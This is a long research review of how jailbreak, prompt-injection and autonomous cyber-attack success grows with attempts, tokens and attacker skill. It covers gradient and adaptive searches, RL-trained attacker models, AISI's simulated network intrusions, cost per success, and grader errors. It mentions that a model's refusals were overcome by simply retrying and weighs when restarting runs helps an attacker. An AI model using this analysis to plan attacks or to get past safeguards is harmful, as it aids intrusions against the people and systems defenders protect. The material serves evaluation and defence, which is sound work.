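Suppose a search starts with a hazard of about 0.001, which doubles every ten steps as the prompt gets closer to one that works. The table compares this rising hazard with a constant one and with one that halves every ten steps.

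| Hazard per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 70 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.001, doubles every ten steps | 1.5% | 10% | 37% | 86% |
| Constant at 0.01 | 10% | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| Starts at 0.04, halves every ten steps | 25% | 39% | 42% | 43% |

The rising hazard gives an S-shaped curve, so this attack looks like the weakest of the three at 10 steps but is the strongest at 70. An S-shape is evidence of a rising hazard only when the budget axis is linear, because a constant hazard also looks S-shaped on a logarithmic axis.

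With the halving hazard, success levels off at 43%, because the hazards add up to only about 0.56 however long the search continues. Success levels off below 100% whenever the hazards have a finite sum and none of them equals 1. If the hazard shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the sum is infinite, so success keeps rising slowly toward 100%, and the share of attacks that have not yet succeeded falls as a power of N.

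The average hazard falls as easier requests drop out, even if the hazard is constant on every request, so a flattening curve doesn't prove that a search has got stuck. Because losing the easier requests can't make the average rise, a rising average means that the hazard is rising on at least some requests.

### Gradient search and model size

Most researchers who measured adaptive attacks plotted success against budget without fitting a formula. Howe and colleagues fitted one, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, most of them classifiers. In one task, the model decided whether an email was spam, and the attack succeeded if the added text reversed a correct answer.

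The team fitted logistic curves, in which the log-odds of success increase linearly with the logarithm of attack compute. If the slope of that line is a, the success rate grows in proportion to compute^a while success is rare, and the failure rate falls in proportion to compute^(−a) once failure is rare.

With a logistic curve, the hazard falls from the start if a is 1 or less, and rises and then falls if a is above 1. For example, with a = 2 and 50% success at 30 steps, the hazard is about 0.7% per step at step 3, 3.3% at step 30 and 0.7% again at step 300.

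This average hazard may differ greatly from the hazard on a single request. Gradient search improves a numerical score step by step, and the attack may succeed only when the score crosses a threshold. A request could then have a hazard near zero for 40 steps and near one on the next. Since requests need different numbers of steps, the average would still be smooth, but its shape would depend on how those numbers vary.

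Howe and colleagues measured attack compute as a fraction of the compute used to train each model, so that a given fraction meant roughly the same number of steps at every size. When they used gradient search on the Pythia models, doubling the attack compute generally raised the odds of success less for larger models on four language tasks. Size made little difference on two simpler tasks, comparing passwords and comparing word lengths. With a different search method, doubling the compute raised the odds more for larger Pythia models on the spam task, so the effect of size depends on both the attack and the task.

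Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran gradient search on models that write full replies, using 200 HarmBench requests and up to ten steps. They plotted success against the average compute spent per request up to the first success, but didn't fit a formula to the curve. If every step uses the same amount of compute, the curve's slope is the average hazard per unit of compute, where hazard is the chance that a request that hasn't yet succeeded will succeed on the next step. A constant hazard gives a straight line.

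In tests on Qwen2.5, attack success within ten steps fell from 99% on the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 73% on the 7-billion-parameter one. The compute needed to reach 50% success rose about 20-fold, but much of this increase comes from the extra compute needed to run a model with 14 times as many parameters.

### Searches that revise their prompts

Using earlier results doesn't guarantee a better attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared an attacker that rewrote its prompt after each failure with one that drew ready-made templates at random. On Qwen3-4B, rewriting succeeded on 98% of requests within ten steps and random templates on 86%. On the final version of Tulu3-8B, rewriting succeeded on 79% and random templates on 90%.

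These two attackers also wrote different kinds of prompts. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of learning by using the same attacking model throughout. The attacker tried to make a GPT-5-series model break a developer's instructions, either in N independent attempts or in N sequential attempts in which it could see the earlier results. Sequential attempts succeeded more often, especially at larger N.

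This is good evidence that learning from earlier results raises the hazard above that of independent attempts. It doesn't show that the hazard rises during the search, because the sequential curve would also rise above the independent one if both hazards fell but the sequential hazard fell more slowly.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a search that levelled off early. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they used one language model to rewrite prompt injections and another to score them from 1 to 10. They point out that a score recording only success or failure would essentially make the search random. Each new request would then have roughly the same chance of succeeding.

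The search succeeded within 800 queries in 69% of the 29 scenarios, which covered various models and defences. In most cases it stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The team plotted these results but didn't fit a curve.

Against GPT-5 Mini without an added defence, the search succeeded on 75% of test cases within 800 queries, and half of these successes took no more than 58 queries. The average hazard was therefore roughly 0.8% per query over the first 58 queries and roughly 0.12% afterwards.

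The remaining cases may have been harder, or the searches may have got stuck. Nasr and colleagues ran one search per scenario, without restarts, and saw large differences between runs. They think several independent runs could do much better. If so, the plateau is a limit of a single search rather than of the whole attack.

Results from a competition with over 500 participants fit this explanation. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, but the most successful participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in only 75% of them. The combined rate of 100% reflects many separate searches as well as human skill.

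### Conversations

In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time within five turns, compared with 35% for a single turn. The paper attributes the increase to the attacker's adaptation. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed 88% of the time, so the increase alone doesn't show that later turns work better than the first. If some requests were harder than others, independent attempts would succeed less than 88% of the time, so adaptation may have helped.

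A fair comparison would give both attacks the same number of queries. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a higher success rate in conversations can come from better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or simply a larger search budget.

*MultiBreak* (2026) reports that attack success increased with the number of turns, by up to 44.8% at six turns in the categories where single prompts did worst. The benchmark groups its prompts by how many turns a successful attack needed, so each turn count covers different requests, and the results don't show how success on the same requests changes as a conversation gets longer.

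Other evidence suggests that the hazard can rise during a conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three open models usually replied safely on the first turn, but the rate of safe replies fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. That rate can fall without the hazard rising, because a model that has already given one harmful reply may keep giving them, and the hazard counts only conversations in which every earlier turn has failed.

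*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) defines a hazard of this kind for each turn, but the event is a model's first wrong answer, not a harmful reply. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents given harmful tasks, and their curve counts whole attack plans rather than turns. Their attacker tried up to ten plans and followed each for up to ten turns, adapting to the agent's replies within the plan.

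They plotted the share of 176 prompts on which at least one plan worked, and also measured how much of each harmful job the agent completed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this second score was 16.0% with a single prompt, 28.0% with five plans and 32.3% with ten. On all five models tested, going from five to ten plans added only 3 to 5 percentage points. These gains could be small because the easier jobs succeeded first, leaving the harder ones.

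Talokar and colleagues estimated how the language of the attack changed the hazard, but they didn't fit a formula for the shape of the curve. On Qwen3-Next, using Telugu instead of English multiplied the hazard per plan by a factor between 0.44 and 0.74. Their method assumes this factor is the same for every plan but allows the hazard itself to rise or fall.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

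The attacking models in these tests kept the same weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make successful kinds of attack more likely, so the attacker can apply what it learned on one request to others. The attacker's budget then also includes the amount of training.

Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker in this way against several defences. Against Data Sentinel, which detects prompt injections, the attacker's score stayed low, then jumped after it found a few partly successful examples and refined them. Against other defences, the score rose gradually. These are training scores rather than success rates, so the step-like jump against Data Sentinel may not mean that the success rate jumped too.

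In *GPT-Red*, Wallace and colleagues compared the trained attacker of that name with GPT-5.5, the model it was built from, on ten data-theft tasks. Both attackers could carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept succeeding. This suggests that training mainly raised the chance of solving the remaining tasks late in the search. The comparison plots progress against tokens used and rests on three runs of each attacker.

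Training can also make attacks less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), success kept improving during training, but the trained attackers' prompts for each request had only 61% to 63% of the original variety. Variety probably falls because rewarding success favours a narrow set of attacks. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that attacks resembling earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those resembling earlier failures.

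The loss of variety can be small. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), trained attackers consistently beat the original Qwen3-8B, including on new goals, and their successful attacks were only slightly less diverse on average. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many different models reduced the loss of variety they had seen when training against a single one.

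A narrow attacker might do well on its first few attempts, then waste later ones on variations that fail for the same reason. This could explain why, in Feng and colleagues' tests, random alterations overtook the trained attack generator ADV-LLM within 15 attempts. To check this explanation, researchers would need to measure success over many attempts before and after training.

### Skill and budget

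A more capable attacker can also do better with the same budget. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models on 50 HarmBench requests. Each attack had up to 25 steps and counted as a success if any step worked. The team tried both revising a prompt step by step and holding a multi-turn conversation, and kept the higher success rate for each pair.

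They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The capability gap, δ, is the log-odds of the attacker's score minus the log-odds of the target's. For each target, they fitted

log-odds of success = kδ + b

This gives an S-shaped curve of success against the capability gap. The median curve (k = 1.5, b = −0.7) predicts 33% success when the two models have equal scores. An attacker that scores 62% on the test would succeed on about 51% of requests against a target that scores 50%, but only 11% against one that scores 80%.

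The horizontal axis here measures skill, and every pair had the same budget of 25 steps, so the fitted curve can't predict success at 250 steps. A better attacker would probably have a higher hazard at many of the 25 steps, which would change the whole curve of success against budget.

A larger capability gap might substitute for more steps at some rate. If the log-odds of success also increased by 1 for each unit of log N, where N is the number of steps, adding one unit to the capability gap would have the same effect as multiplying N by about 4.5. Estimating the actual rate would require testing many attackers with several different limits on steps.

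A stronger attack method shifted the fitted curve left but hardly changed its slope. Changing the grader that gave the attacker feedback made almost no difference to success within 25 steps. The two attackers in that test therefore seem to have learned little from their scores, though they may have learned from the target's replies.

General capability is an imperfect measure of skill at attack or defence. Several early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their test scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median curve. They also warn that training could make a weaker model a much stronger attacker without raising its test score to match. GPT-Red is a likely example, because its specialised training let it succeed more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of calls to the target.

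## How agents' success grows with steps and tokens

An agent attacking a computer network needs many turns, and it rereads its recent history at each one. At 100,000 tokens per turn, 1,000 turns use 100 million tokens. When the history gets too long, the software that runs the agent replaces the older part with a summary. In the main tests by McFadyen and colleagues, this happened once the history passed 130,000 tokens.

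Most of the public evidence comes from AISI, which tested agents on simulated networks and on shorter hacking tasks. Performance on both grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. A simple explanation is that each task takes some minimum amount of work, so a larger budget lets agents complete more tasks.

### Simulated networks

AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on its two simulated networks. In The Last Ones, the 32-step attack, the agent starts with access to a company's network and has to reach a protected database through steps such as stealing passwords and moving between machines. Cooling Tower is the 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

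Performance grew log-linearly with the number of tokens, with no plateau up to 100 million. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the attacker needs no technical skill to get this gain. The 59% seems to be a relative increase, not percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens, and a 59% increase would make that 15.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an average of 16 steps for the same model with up to 100 million tokens.

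If an agent completes about six more steps for each tenfold increase in tokens, each additional step requires roughly 47% more tokens in total. If that pace continued, Opus 4.6 would need around 50 billion tokens to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones on average. Newer models finished with far fewer tokens. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

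According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. The models in the original study completed at most 3 of its 7 steps. With so few runs, the rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could be luck, but the first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

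The evidence for a log-linear curve is weaker than the evidence that more tokens help. For several models, AISI used 10 or 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. The larger budgets also cover only a single tenfold range, over which several other curves would look much like a log-linear one.

AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

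### Short hacking tasks

AISI also uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. They range from tasks for people with some technical background to ones for experts with ten years' experience. In its work with Irregular, AISI found that success on these tasks grew log-linearly with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, a gain of 3.4 percentage points per doubling. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

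McFadyen and colleagues analysed results from ten models on 71 of these tasks, with five runs per task. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models had steeper curves, and the ranking by steepness almost matched the order of release.

The token budget therefore affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI tracks each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes 80% of the time. For models released over the previous year, the growth trend in this horizon was about 60% steeper when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task than when it allowed 2.5 million.

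### How minimum budgets add up to a log-linear curve

If an agent always succeeds at a task when its budget is at least T tokens and always fails when it is smaller, the curve of success rate against budget for that task is a step. AISI saw something close to this with GPT-5.5 on its six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. The model succeeded on every attempt at five of them with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and at the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

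Across many tasks with different values of T, the success rate at a budget B is the share of tasks with T no larger than B, so the curve is the cumulative distribution of the minimum budgets. Its slope at a given budget depends on how many tasks have their minimum near that budget. If equal numbers of tasks have their minimum in each tenfold range, the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic budget axis, which means growth is log-linear.

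For example, if the minimum budgets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 to 100 million tokens, the success rate between those limits is

(log₁₀ B − 4) / 4

This adds 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase, or 7.5 for each doubling. The table compares it with a bell curve for log T, centred on one million tokens with a standard deviation of a factor of ten.

| Token budget | Evenly spread minimums | Bell-shaped spread |
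|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 25% | 16% |
| 1 million | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 75% | 84% |
| 100 million | 100% | 98% |

The bell-shaped spread gives an S-shaped curve, but this curve is also nearly straight from 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Success can therefore grow roughly log-linearly even if the spread isn't perfectly even, as long as it has no large gaps or clusters in the tested range. The growth must end when the budget exceeds the largest minimum.

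This account also explains why older models can have flatter curves. If a model fails half of the tasks however many tokens it gets, the evenly spread curve rises by only 12.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens and stops at 50%. A newer model that did the same tasks with a tenth of the tokens would have the same curve shifted to the left. Its curve would be steeper only if it also did more of the tasks, did them more reliably, or needed more similar numbers of tokens for each.

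McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the capture-the-flag tasks, solved those within their ability more consistently, and used fewer tokens on them. On most of the study's benchmarks, the first two improvements were more regular than the reduction in tokens.

Real tasks don't have perfectly sharp minimums, because two runs on the same task can take different routes. McFadyen and colleagues scored each run 0 until its first success and 1 from then on, and averaged these scores over all runs. The resulting curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of the tokens used up to the first success, with failed runs counted as never succeeding.

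Some of the spread therefore comes from luck within a task and not from differences between tasks, and the average curve can't separate the two.

The slope also depends on which tasks the testers chose. With only expert tasks, success might stay near zero up to several million tokens and then rise quickly. Adding easy tasks would raise the start of the curve and flatten the rest.

### Human time and tokens

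One reason minimum budgets vary so widely is that tasks differ in length. AISI found the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed on each of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This minimum rose with the time a skilled human would need, roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0.

If tokens are proportional to human time raised to the power a, then

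log T = constant + a · log(human time)

Tasks that are evenly spread in the logarithm of human time are then evenly spread in the logarithm of tokens, so the success curve is log-linear. Suppose a test contains tasks that take humans from one to 1,000 minutes. With a = 1, the minimum token budgets also span a factor of 1,000, and success rises by 33 points per tenfold increase in tokens. With a = 0.7, they span a factor of only 126, and success rises by 48 points.

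AISI's 8% gain between 10 million and 50 million tokens works out to about 11 points per tenfold increase, a much gentler slope. Part of the difference could come from the large variation AISI found around the trend, which spreads the minimum budgets over a wider range. The models may also have been unable to do some of the remaining tasks at any budget.

For the leading models, raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the 80% time horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. If the budget were the only obstacle, and the tokens needed grew as task length to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, the horizon would have grown 20 to 72 times. Long tasks probably also fail because the agent makes a mistake that it can't undo, and succeeding 80% of the time may take many more tokens than the successful run that used the fewest. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation,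 since the longest task in the set takes about 12 hours.

The exponent may also be unreliable. AISI says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. Taken literally, the thousandfold increase from a minute to an hour implies an exponent of 1.7. But these are very round numbers, and GPT-5.5's success at eight-hour tasks with 2.5 million tokens suggests that the larger ones are too high for recent models on cyber tasks.

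### Why long chains look like steps

A network attack fails if any essential step fails. Suppose an attack has 32 such steps and each try at a step works 90% of the time. With one try per step, the attack succeeds 3.4% of the time (0.9³²). If the agent has enough tokens for two tries at each step, the chance of getting past a step rises to 99%, and the attack succeeds 72.5% of the time. With three tries, it succeeds 97% of the time.

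More generally, if a try fails with probability q and the agent gets r tries at each step, the chance of finishing all 32 steps is

(1 − q^r)³²

The second column of results below uses a weaker agent, whose tries work only 30% of the time.

| Tries per step | 32 steps, 90% per try | 32 steps, 30% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | near 0 |
| 2 | 72.5% | near 0 |
| 3 | 97% | near 0 |
| 5 | near 100% | 0.3% |
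| 10 | near 100% | 40% |
| 20 | near 100% | 97% |

An agent's success rate rises sharply once the average number of steps it would fail, 32·q^r, falls below about one. For the stronger agent, this average is 3.2 with one try per step and 0.32 with two. The weaker agent needs about ten tries per step to bring it down to about one, so a test that stopped at five would make the network look almost safe from that agent.

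Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting full completions. With one try per step, the stronger agent completes an average of 8.7 steps before it fails, but finishes the whole chain only 3.4% of the time. With two tries per step, the average rises to 27. This is a good reason for AISI to report average steps as well as full completions.

Even without retries, a chain takes a minimum amount of work, which helps explain why no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about one step per million tokens. At that rate, 32 steps would take about 33 million.

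The close match is partly a coincidence, because later steps seem to take longer. The best run in AISI's original study completed 22 steps, which AISI equated with about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack. By those estimates, the first 22 steps take a human an average of about 16 minutes each, and the last ten about 48 minutes each. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to about 20 hours. If each step needs more of the budget than the last, the number of steps completed grows more slowly as the budget increases. This could explain why average progress was roughly log-linear even though full completion came suddenly.

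The Zero Energy results also fit a steep rise in success with running time on a single long task. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The success rate would therefore have been 0% with a five-hour limit and about 50% with a 15.4-hour limit.

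The earlier GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, so its curve lies further to the right. Its record of 11 successes leaves out runs that didn't finish. If any of those runs ended because they were slow, its success rate within a fixed budget would be below 100%.

### Where the curves level off

If each task an agent can do requires a minimum budget of steps or tokens, the success curve levels off when none of the remaining tasks can be done within the tested range. Those tasks may need a larger budget, or the model may be unable to do them at all.

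McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained in the last doubling before the token limit. They called growth weak if it was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview showed weak growth, while three other models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high number of steps.

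A plateau here means that none of a model's five runs gained a further step between 50 million and 100 million tokens. A larger sample could easily show a slow rise instead. AISI had reported that the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

Some models stop at a particular obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could no longer plan over such a long run. More retries would help only if the model had some chance of completing the next step.

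Until late 2025, most models' success on cyber tasks levelled off early. AISI attributes this to their trouble keeping track of progress, recovering from failures and planning far ahead. It also notes that METR's results suggest continued growth may not extend to all software tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points.

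AISI thinks that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions that another model grades, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and going from there to 10 million added about 0.3 points. But half of those runs received a score after every answer and still levelled off, so missing feedback can't fully explain the result. Some answers may depend on medical knowledge that the model doesn't have.

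Feedback mattered more on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they didn't. In the cyber tests, the models always learned whether they had completed the task. Hackers often get similar feedback from the system they're attacking, such as whether a stolen password works.

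### Cost per success and when to start again

A longer run isn't always the best use of tokens. Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular both found that on difficult tasks, this measure follows a U-shaped curve as the token limit rises. At low limits, almost no runs succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as more runs finish, then climbs again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal error or can't solve the problem.

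Suppose an attacker makes 100 runs at one task and stops each run when it succeeds. Five runs succeed at 5 million tokens, 25 more at 10 million, 15 more at 20 million and 3 more at 50 million. The last column below shows the chance of at least one success if the attacker instead splits 100 million tokens into independent runs of the given length.

| Limit per run | Success rate per run | Tokens per success | At least one success with 100 million tokens |
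|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5% | 100 million | 64% |
| 10 million | 30% | 33 million | 97% |
| 20 million | 45% | 37 million | 95% |
| 50 million | 48% | 69 million | 73% |

Runs of 50 million tokens have the highest success rate, but runs of 10 million use the fewest tokens per success. An attacker who can start again would stop most failing runs early. In general, continuing a run is worthwhile only while its chance of success per additional token is higher than the average number of successes per token across all runs.

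If the hazard per token were constant, the average number of tokens used per success would be the same at every token limit, and splitting the token budget across several runs would make no difference. A U-shape therefore implies that the average hazard first rises and later falls. The rise must happen within at least some tasks, for example because an agent can't succeed until it has done the early steps. The fall could happen because agents get stuck or because only the harder tasks are left.

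McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. They counted a task as a success if any run succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
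| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The percentages are averages over six models at the largest budget tested, between 5 million and 30 million tokens. Short runs helped most on questions that a model can answer without a long series of actions. On the other three benchmarks, short runs overtook a single run only near the largest budget. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did better with one long run.

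The comparison didn't include the cyber tasks. Judging by the 30-million-token minimum on The Last Ones, ten runs of 10 million tokens would all end too early there, while a single run with the same total of 100 million might succeed. Once each run is long enough, more runs help. If a model completes the network in 30% of its runs, at least one of five independent runs will succeed 83% of the time.

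*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) makes a similar comparison on tasks where solutions vary in quality. It uses Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one side draws ten independent solutions and the other draws one, the best of the 11 is ten times as likely to come from the first side. Independent sampling therefore gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget.

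Across four benchmarks and four agent systems, agents kept improving as they used more tokens, from 100,000 to 100 million, but the rating gained per tenfold increase peaked and then declined. Independent attempts alone would give an attacker log-linear growth in rating, at 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Once extending a session gains less than that, starting another session adds more.

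Prices complicate these comparisons further. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, and the extra runs wouldn't help if they all stalled at the same step.

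### Networks without defenders

Neither The Last Ones nor Cooling Tower had active defenders. According to AISI, the networks also lacked defensive tools, and the agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the tests can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

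Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Zero Energy follows many good security practices but had no security team watching either. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Without that head start, the model might have needed more time and tokens, but it would not necessarily have failed.

Extra tokens give an agent more opportunities to succeed, but on a real network a longer attack also gives defenders more opportunities to notice it. If an attack takes 30 million tokens and defenders have a 5% chance of stopping it during each million, the agent would finish only 21% of the time, and a larger budget for the same run wouldn't help. If the attack took 100 million tokens, it would succeed 0.6% of the time. Retries that make a long chain likely to succeed in a simulation without defenders could therefore make it likely to fail on a monitored network.

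Separate runs against the same organisation might not be independent, because defenders who catch one attack can close the route it used. An earlier run can also make a later one easier. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model used the progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. RAND recommends that tests of offensive hacking include active defenders.

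Real software can also be harder to break into than a test network, even when nobody is defending it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in every finished run on Zero Energy, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in these tests and found several previously unknown flaws. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

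AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards of the models it tested on Zero Energy. Someone using the public versions would have to get past those safeguards, perhaps repeatedly during a long attack. Safeguards on open models can be much weaker. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the short hacking tasks, AISI got it to comply by retrying a few times.

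## How prompt sets, graders and stopping rules change the measured curve

The measured curve of attack success depends on the test as well as the attack. Two graders can give the same responses success rates that differ by a factor of 15, and a test that stops at the first success can make a request look easier than it is. Some of these effects change the curve's shape, so they can create or hide the plateaus and exponential falls that the rival accounts are meant to explain.

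### Grader errors over many attempts

If a grader wrongly marks one safe response in 1,000 as a success, the error hardly affects a test with one attempt. But over 1,000 attempts on a request that the attack can never break, the grader has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success (1 − 0.999^1000). The table below applies the same error rate to requests of different difficulty.

| Real chance per attempt | Real success within 1,000 attempts | Recorded success within 1,000 attempts | Share of recorded successes that are real |
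|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | near 100% | near 100% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 67% | 9% |
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 0% |

The errors do most damage on the hardest requests, which is how they can produce a false exponential fall at large budgets.

Missed successes distort the curve less if the grader misses the same share on every request. A grader that misses 70% of successes multiplies each small p by 0.3, which moves the curve to the right by a factor of 3.3 without changing its shape. But if the grader misses every success on certain requests, the curve levels off too early.

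Correcting errors after the test can also create a false plateau. To reduce false alarms, the program that Hughes and colleagues used ignored responses of 50 words or fewer, near-copies of the request, and responses in which the model only tried to decipher the scrambled text. Human reviewers still overturned some successes that the automatic grader had accepted. By then the program had stopped attacking those requests, so they counted as unbroken for the rest of the curve, even if it had tried only a few hundred of the 10,000 permitted versions. This explains the apparent plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Hughes and colleagues suggest resuming such runs where they stopped.

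Hard requests are the most likely to drop out this way. At the error rate in the table, a request with a 0.01% chance of real success per attempt would get a false success before a real one about ten times out of eleven.

### Two graders on the same responses

Biroli gave 12 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to both the Granite grader and the stricter HarmBench grader. Granite marked 4.4% of them as successes and the HarmBench grader marked 0.3%. In a blind check of 500 responses from a separate run on the same model, people agreed with 14% of the successes Granite marked and 79% of those the HarmBench grader marked.

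The stricter grader also missed more. Of the harmful responses that at least one grader flagged, Granite caught 85% and the HarmBench grader caught 30%. Both may have missed many others, because people who checked 96 responses that both graders had passed judged 3 of them at least partly harmful. Both graders passed about 3.8 million of the run's 4 million responses. If 3% of the passed responses were harmful, the graders missed roughly 120,000, about four times as many as they caught between them. This estimate rests on three responses, but even at the low end of the 95% interval, about 1%, the graders would have missed more than they caught.

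Changing the grader changed the shape of the fitted curve as well as its level. A typical request had a p of about 4.6% with Granite as the grader and 0.15% with the HarmBench grader. The spread of difficulty, σ, roughly doubled, from 0.55 to 1.16. In the barrier model, this would make the exponent drift more than four times more slowly in the long run. The bell-shaped distributions fitted the data from both graders, which suggests that the model's general form is more reliable than its constants.

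Feng and colleagues found smaller differences between graders on HarmBench requests. With random text alterations against Llama 3.1 8B, success at 1,000 attempts was 98% under the HarmBench grader and 88% under a general-purpose language model, which marked about five times as many requests as failures. With the first grader, the attack reached 95% success after 484 attempts, but with the second it had not reached that level after 1,000. For the trained generator ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, the two graders differed by only three percentage points.

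The HarmBench grader was the more lenient of the two in all six of these comparisons, but the stricter in Biroli's. A grader's strictness is therefore relative, and the same correction wouldn't work for every study.

### Finding a good answer and recognising it

An attacker who gets a successful response still has to find it among the others. Refusals are easy to discard, but a confident answer with the wrong details is harder to spot, especially for someone who lacks the knowledge they want from the model.

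If an attacker acts on the first response that an automatic grader accepts, the chance that this response is actually harmful doesn't rise with the number of attempts. The last column of the first table gives this chance. For a request with a p of 0.01%, it stays at 9% even as ASR@N approaches 100%. On the 20 hardest requests in Biroli's audit, only 2 of the 97 responses that Granite alone had accepted were harmful. Attackers who can test an answer, for instance by running a program or trying a password, don't face this limit.

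The measured curve also depends on how success is defined. Hughes and colleagues counted any response with information relevant to the harmful request as a success, even if it was incomplete, because small pieces can still be misused. They report that most successes were comprehensive. Requiring a complete and correct answer would lower the curve, and might change its exponent if complete answers are especially rare on hard requests.

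A successful prompt may also fail when it is sent again. Hughes and colleagues found that successful text prompts worked again 30% of the time on average, with rates of about 45% on the two Claude models, 25% on the two GPT models and 15% on the two Gemini models. Successful images worked again 25% of the time and speech 15%, and the paper's introduction gives the overall rate as about 20%.

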